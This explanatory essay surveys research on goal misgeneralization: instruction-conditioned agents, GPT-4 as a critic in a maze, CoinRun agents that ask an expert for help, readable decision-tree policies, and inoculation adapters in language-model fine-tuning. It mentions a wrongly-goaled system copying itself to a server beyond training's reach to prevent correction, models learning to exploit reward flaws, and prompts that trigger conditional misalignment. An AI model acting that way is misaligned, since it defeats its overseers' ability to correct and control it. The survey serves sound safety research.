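In CoinRun, the rewards are consistent with pursuing either the coin or the end of the level, but the instruction "collect the coin" names only the coin. *Goal-conditioned* agents receive a description of the task along with each observation, and learn one policy for many tasks. Starace's 2023 master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces*, examined this approach as a remedy for goal misgeneralization. The thesis's code, listed on Ecosyste.ms, builds on BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, and includes videos of agents carrying out commands such as "go to the key".

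Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe Starace's approach as influencing the agent's inductive bias. That is more accurate than saying the instruction gives the agent its goal, because the agent may have learned the words in levels where the goal and the cue coincide.

Suppose one designer writes "coin" above every CoinRun level and the other writes "end". The network has not been trained on either word before and starts with random numbers for each. Swapping the words would not change the probability of any outcome, so on average the two designers still get agents that behave alike. Their success rates therefore still add up to at most 1, as in the two-designer proof. The word "coin" comes to mean whatever earned the reward while the word was on the screen, which could be the coin or the end of the level.

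Other tasks can give the word a meaning. Suppose the instruction is "key" in half the levels, which have a key in a random place, and "coin" in the other half, which have the coin at the end. An agent could learn to go to whatever object the instruction names. It could also learn to go to the key when it reads "key" and to the end when it reads "coin". Both policies earn full reward. The first needs only one rule, so a network biased toward simple rules may well learn it, but the rewards don't require it. A network that has already learned the word from ordinary text or captioned pictures has a further advantage, because that earlier data shows coins in many places and so provides the evidence that separates the goal from the cue.

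An agent that understands its instruction only roughly can pursue the wrong goal. *STEVE-1* (2023) describes a Minecraft agent that can take a video clip as its instruction. After a clip of someone punching a cow, it may run to the nearest animal and punch that. The researchers noticed that such mistakes became rarer with more training data. When asked to look up and punch a tree, a version trained on less data often looked up and punched the air, while one trained on more data first walked to a tree. The paper also points out that interpreting the clip loosely helps when the exact item in it isn't nearby.

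Instructions can also be ambiguous. In the maze where the target was always a yellow line, "go to the line" would have ruled out the yellow gem, but "go to the yellow one" would not. *Overcoming Referential Ambiguity in Language-Guided Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* studies two remedies from cognitive science, a teacher who selects the right instructions and a learner who infers the teacher's preferences. However, a teacher who doesn't suspect that the agent is following colour has little reason to say "the line" instead of "the yellow one".

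### A language model as critic

Designers could use a language model to evaluate an agent's behaviour, because the model already has a concept of cheese. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo in the maze with the cheese in the upper right corner. They placed the cheese at random within a region of that corner and varied the region's size from 1 to 10.

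The researchers trained the mouse for 50 million steps with the game's own reward. Then they gave GPT-4 300 of the mouse's paths, written out as text, and asked how the training might fail to carry over to other settings. In 80% of the queries, GPT-4's answer included the problem that nothing separated the cheese from its location. One published answer lists eight possible problems, including moving walls, larger mazes and fake cheeses. The researchers acted only on the one about location, which was the failure they had set out to study. A designer who didn't already know the cue would have had to investigate the whole list.

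Next, they put the mouse in mazes with the cheese anywhere, recorded 158 paths and had GPT-4 compare them in 1,800 pairs. GPT-4 chose the second path of a pair more often than the first (56% against 43%), so they asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They then trained a *reward model*, a network that assigns rewards in a way that reproduces the preferences. If the model gives two paths total rewards of R₁ and R₂, it predicts that GPT-4 will prefer the first with probability

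exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

For totals of 3 and 1, this is 88%. When the reward model predicted a clear preference, it agreed with GPT-4 at least 95% of the time, but it recognized only about half of GPT-4's clear preferences. Finally, the mouse trained for another 25 million steps in its original mazes, with the reward model replacing the game's reward.

In test mazes, this mouse scored higher than a mouse trained throughout on the game's reward for seven of the ten region sizes, with the largest gain at size 4. It did no better at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner during training. The reward model had the missing information, because the prompt told GPT-4 that the mouse should get to the cheese, and the preferences came from mazes where the cheese had moved. But the mouse then trained only in mazes with the cheese in the corner. In those mazes, an accurate reward model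 gives the same reward for reaching the cheese as for reaching the corner, so its rewards couldn't teach the mouse which one was the goal.

Continuing to train the agent in the mazes with moved cheese would have given it the missing information, much as Armstrong and colleagues did in CoinRun with their learned coin reward. Nait El Barj and Sautory mention continued training as the straightforward solution but set it aside because they wanted a method for cases where the designer cannot alter the training environment or obtain the true reward in the new one. Under that restriction, the method cannot work for a perfectly correlated cue, however good the critic is.

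GPT-4 was not a very good critic. It judged correctly whether a path reached the cheese in 77% of 100 cases, where guessing would have scored about 50%. It solved only 10% of 50 mazes itself, though none needed more than three moves. Nait El Barj and Sautory see this as a hopeful sign that a supervisor can judge a task it cannot do. Newer models would probably judge the paths better, but someone would still have to tell them that the intended goal is the cheese.

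### Asking an expert at the right moment

An agent could also keep its wrong goal but ask for help whenever that goal might make it act wrongly. CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, published a test of this idea in CoinRun in 2024. The agent had trained on levels with the coin at the end. Whenever it asked for help, a second agent, the expert, chose its next action. The expert had trained on levels with moved coins and stood in for a supervisor who knows what to do.

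The researchers first tried five signals for when the agent should ask for help, all based on its action probabilities, such as a low probability for its most likely action. They set the thresholds from the training levels. For example, if the agent asks whenever that probability is in the lowest 20% of its training values, it asks in about 20% of steps. Across 1,000 levels with moved coins, the agent collected more coins with each of the five signals than without help, even when it seldom asked. No signal was significantly better than the others.

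However, the agent mostly asked for help at the far right wall, where the coin had been in training, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of the level. In CoinRun, the expert could still send the agent back to the coin. In a task where the first mistake is serious, the request would come too late to prevent it.

The second approach used anomaly detectors, networks that learn what normal training data look like and give unusual inputs a high score. They worked better on the agent's internal features than on raw images, where the coin takes up far fewer pixels than the background and the monsters. But an agent that asked for help at random moments did about as well as agents using these detectors, and clearly better than agents using the five signals based on action probabilities. The researchers suspect that random requests spread the expert's guidance over the whole level, so more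 of it arrives before the agent makes a mistake.

To see how much better an agent could do, they trained two helpers directly on the test levels to decide when the expert should take over. One received the picture and the other only the first agent's internal features. Both earned more reward than every other method and than the expert playing alone, but they chose different moments for the expert to take over.

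| What the helper received | Share of steps with a request, coin present | Share of steps with a request, coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| The picture | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The second helper asked near ledges, which often had a coin on them, but did not respond to the coin itself. The researchers infer that the agent's internal features do not represent the coin. Shah and colleagues' test with an invisible coin also suggested this. If the features are the same with and without a coin in view, any rule that uses only those features must make the same decision in both cases, so a more sensitive detector won't help.

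Detection also assumes that a situation looks unfamiliar when the goal and the cue no longer coincide. A new kind of monster may look very unfamiliar but provide no information about the agent's goal. For Shah and colleagues' scheduling assistant, a request to meet a friend in the first weeks of the pandemic would have looked much like the hundreds before it.

An agent cannot learn when to ask from perfectly correlated training levels either. If a request reduces reward by c and a wrong action reduces it by L, asking is worthwhile when the probability of being wrong is above c/L, which is 5% if c is 0.5 and L is 10. An agent that pursues the cue is never wrong in training, so it would estimate this probability as zero and learn not to ask. CHAI's researchers left the penalty for asking out of the agent's reward because it varies widely between applications, and compared methods at equal rates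 of asking.

The habit of asking questions can itself generalize badly, as it did when the language model Gopher asked pointless ones. An Alignment Forum post, *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, also warns against relying on later correction. Continued learning does not remove the problem, because a system still has to act in each new situation on what it has learned so far. A system with the wrong goal might even prevent the correction, for example by running a copy of itself on a server that the training process doesn't reach.

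### Reading the policy

If a person could read the agent's policy, they could see which feature drives its actions before deploying it, without relying on the agent to notice anything. *Decision trees* are among the easiest policies to read. A tree reaches a decision by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, usually about one feature at a time. Gradient descent normally needs functions that change smoothly, and trees change in steps. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) develops a way to train trees with gradient descent and applies it to reinforcement learning. The thesis includes a case study on detecting goal misgeneralization.

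Training the tree directly as the policy lets a reader inspect the rules that decide the agent's actions. Researchers can also train a neural network first and then fit a tree that imitates it, but the imitation may differ from the network. The tree might then steer toward the coin while the network, which runs the agent, steers toward the end.

In the one-move game, a decision tree can earn full reward with a single test, either "Is the coin on the right?" or "Is the end on the right?", and training doesn't favor either. Unlike a network with 0.1 of its weight on the coin and 0.9 on the end, the tree follows one feature entirely, and anyone can see which.

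A designer who wants the agent to get the coin, and who can see which feature each tree tests, can discard the wrong trees and train again. If 30% of training runs produce a tree that tests for the coin, nine runs give a 96% chance of at least one. If the inductive bias never favours the coin, more runs won't help and the designer has to change something else. The designer's choice of trees supplies the missing information, because a designer who wanted the agent to reach the end of the level would keep the trees that this one rejects.

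Knowing which features a policy uses doesn't tell us whether it should use them. Marton gives an example of a tree that decides on bank loans in a simulated dataset. It refuses anyone who already has a loan, then anyone whose balance is below 10,354.5, then anyone who is not older than 26.5. A reader can see that age decides some cases, but not whether age is a reasonable criterion, a stand-in for income or illegal discrimination. Judging that requires knowledge of banking and law that the tree doesn't contain.

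A tree's questions must also be about features that people recognize. An agent that receives a colour picture of 64 × 64 pixels gets 12,288 numbers, and a reader learns very little from a question about whether one of them exceeds 0.4. Marton notes that tree-based models struggle with images and text. Readable trees are therefore most useful where someone has already listed the relevant features, but if that list omitted the cue, the tree would not show it.

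A second kind of inspection infers rules from what the agent does. *Detecting and Mitigating Goal Misgeneralisation with Logical Interpretability Tools*, a thesis at Utrecht University, uses programs that generate several different explanations for an agent's behaviour in toy environments. A list with both "goes to the coin" and "goes to the end" would alert a designer to the ambiguity. But if the behaviour comes only from levels where the coin is at the end, both explanations fit it equally well. To choose between them, the designer needs either the agent's behaviour in other levels or access to its internal workings. With internal access, it also matters which part of the agent the designer inspects, since Langosco and colleagues' actor and critic had learned different proxies.

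### Supplying the unwanted trait during fine-tuning

Developers of language models have a related problem during *fine-tuning*, the further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples. The examples may teach an unwanted trait along with the wanted one. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, for instance, can make a model behave badly on unrelated topics, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*.

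*Inoculation prompting*, which two groups introduced in 2025, adds an instruction during fine-tuning that asks the model for the unwanted behaviour. The instruction already accounts for that behaviour in the examples, so there is less pressure to change the model's weights to produce it. Developers remove the instruction when they use the model. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and cites a 2025 result in which the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in a production training system where the model had learned to exploit flaws in its reward.

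The method fails when a prompt can't bring out the unwanted trait because the model refuses or lacks the ability. Riché and colleagues therefore replace the prompt with an *adapter*, a small, removable set of extra model weights. They first train an inoculation adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait. They then freeze it and train a second adapter on the actual task, where both the wanted and unwanted traits occur. Afterward, they discard the first adapter and keep the second.

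One of their experiments comes close to perfect correlation. The model trained on French answers in which a cipher had shifted every letter, so the training data contained no ordinary French words. The wanted trait was coherent French, with or without the cipher, and the unwanted one was the ability to write coherent answers in the cipher. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model began to learn the cipher, and its score for the decoded French rose from close to 0 after 5,000 examples to about 0.05 after 15,000 and above 0.20 after 50,000. Inoculation prompting failed to prevent this, since the model could not use the cipher on request. With the adapter, the model learned to answer in French without reliably acquiring the cipher.

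This doesn't contradict the two-designer proof. A designer who wanted the cipher and not the French could use the same task examples but would train the inoculation adapter on ordinary French. The adapter therefore supplies the information about which trait is unwanted, which someone has to know before the main training starts. Riché and colleagues confirmed that the adapter's content matters. A frozen adapter with random weights of the same overall size had about the same effect as no adapter, and one trained on an unrelated trait suppressed the unwanted trait much less.

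### Why this may not carry over to the coin

The cipher and the French always appear together, but they account for different parts of each answer. Once the first adapter supplies the letter shifts, the model still has to learn which French words to use. But the coin and the end of the level both account for the direction the agent should take.

In the one-move game, suppose the end's signal is three times as strong as the coin's, and a frozen component already supplies part of the right answer by following the end. Gradient descent then splits the remainder between the coin and the end in the usual ratio of 1 to 9. The table gives the learned contributions and the agent's behaviour after the designer removes the frozen component.

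| Part of the answer that the frozen component supplies | Learned from the coin | Learned from the end | Where the agent goes when the two are apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | To the end |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.36 | To the end |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | No preference |

Inoculation weakens both tendencies equally in this simple model, and at full strength the agent learns nothing. It can remove an unwanted trait when the wanted one still adds something, but the goal adds nothing to a perfectly correlated cue. A real network might split what is left to learn unequally between the two, and nobody seems to have tried inoculation on CoinRun or the maze.

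### Side effects of inoculation

The language-model results also show that suppressing an unwanted trait more strongly can weaken the wanted one. Riché and colleagues compared three versions of the adapter with four other methods in nine set-ups, using models from five families. The basic version suppressed unwanted traits strongly but kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did. The other two versions add *gates*, which learn when and how strongly to apply the frozen adapter. These versions kept more of the wanted trait but suppressed the unwanted one less. On average, the three versions offered the best trade-offs, but the results varied a lot between set-ups, and the confidence intervals are too wide to show how large the improvement is.

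Inoculation prompting can also teach the model to show the unwanted trait only when something resembles the training prompt, so the trait seems to have gone when it has become conditional. Riché and colleagues tested for this with prompts that did not ask for misbehaviour. Some shared words with the inoculation prompt, some copied its sentence structure, and some negated it, such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant." All three kinds brought back misaligned answers in models trained with inoculation prompting.

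The basic adapter created no such triggers in the three set-ups the researchers examined. The version with one set of gates created a few weak ones. The version that also gates the task adapter created several clear ones, though they were still weaker than those from prompting. An automated search for harmful prompts found none that made models trained with the basic adapter or the first gated version significantly worse than the original model. The researchers call this weak evidence, since a search can miss triggers nobody thought to look for.
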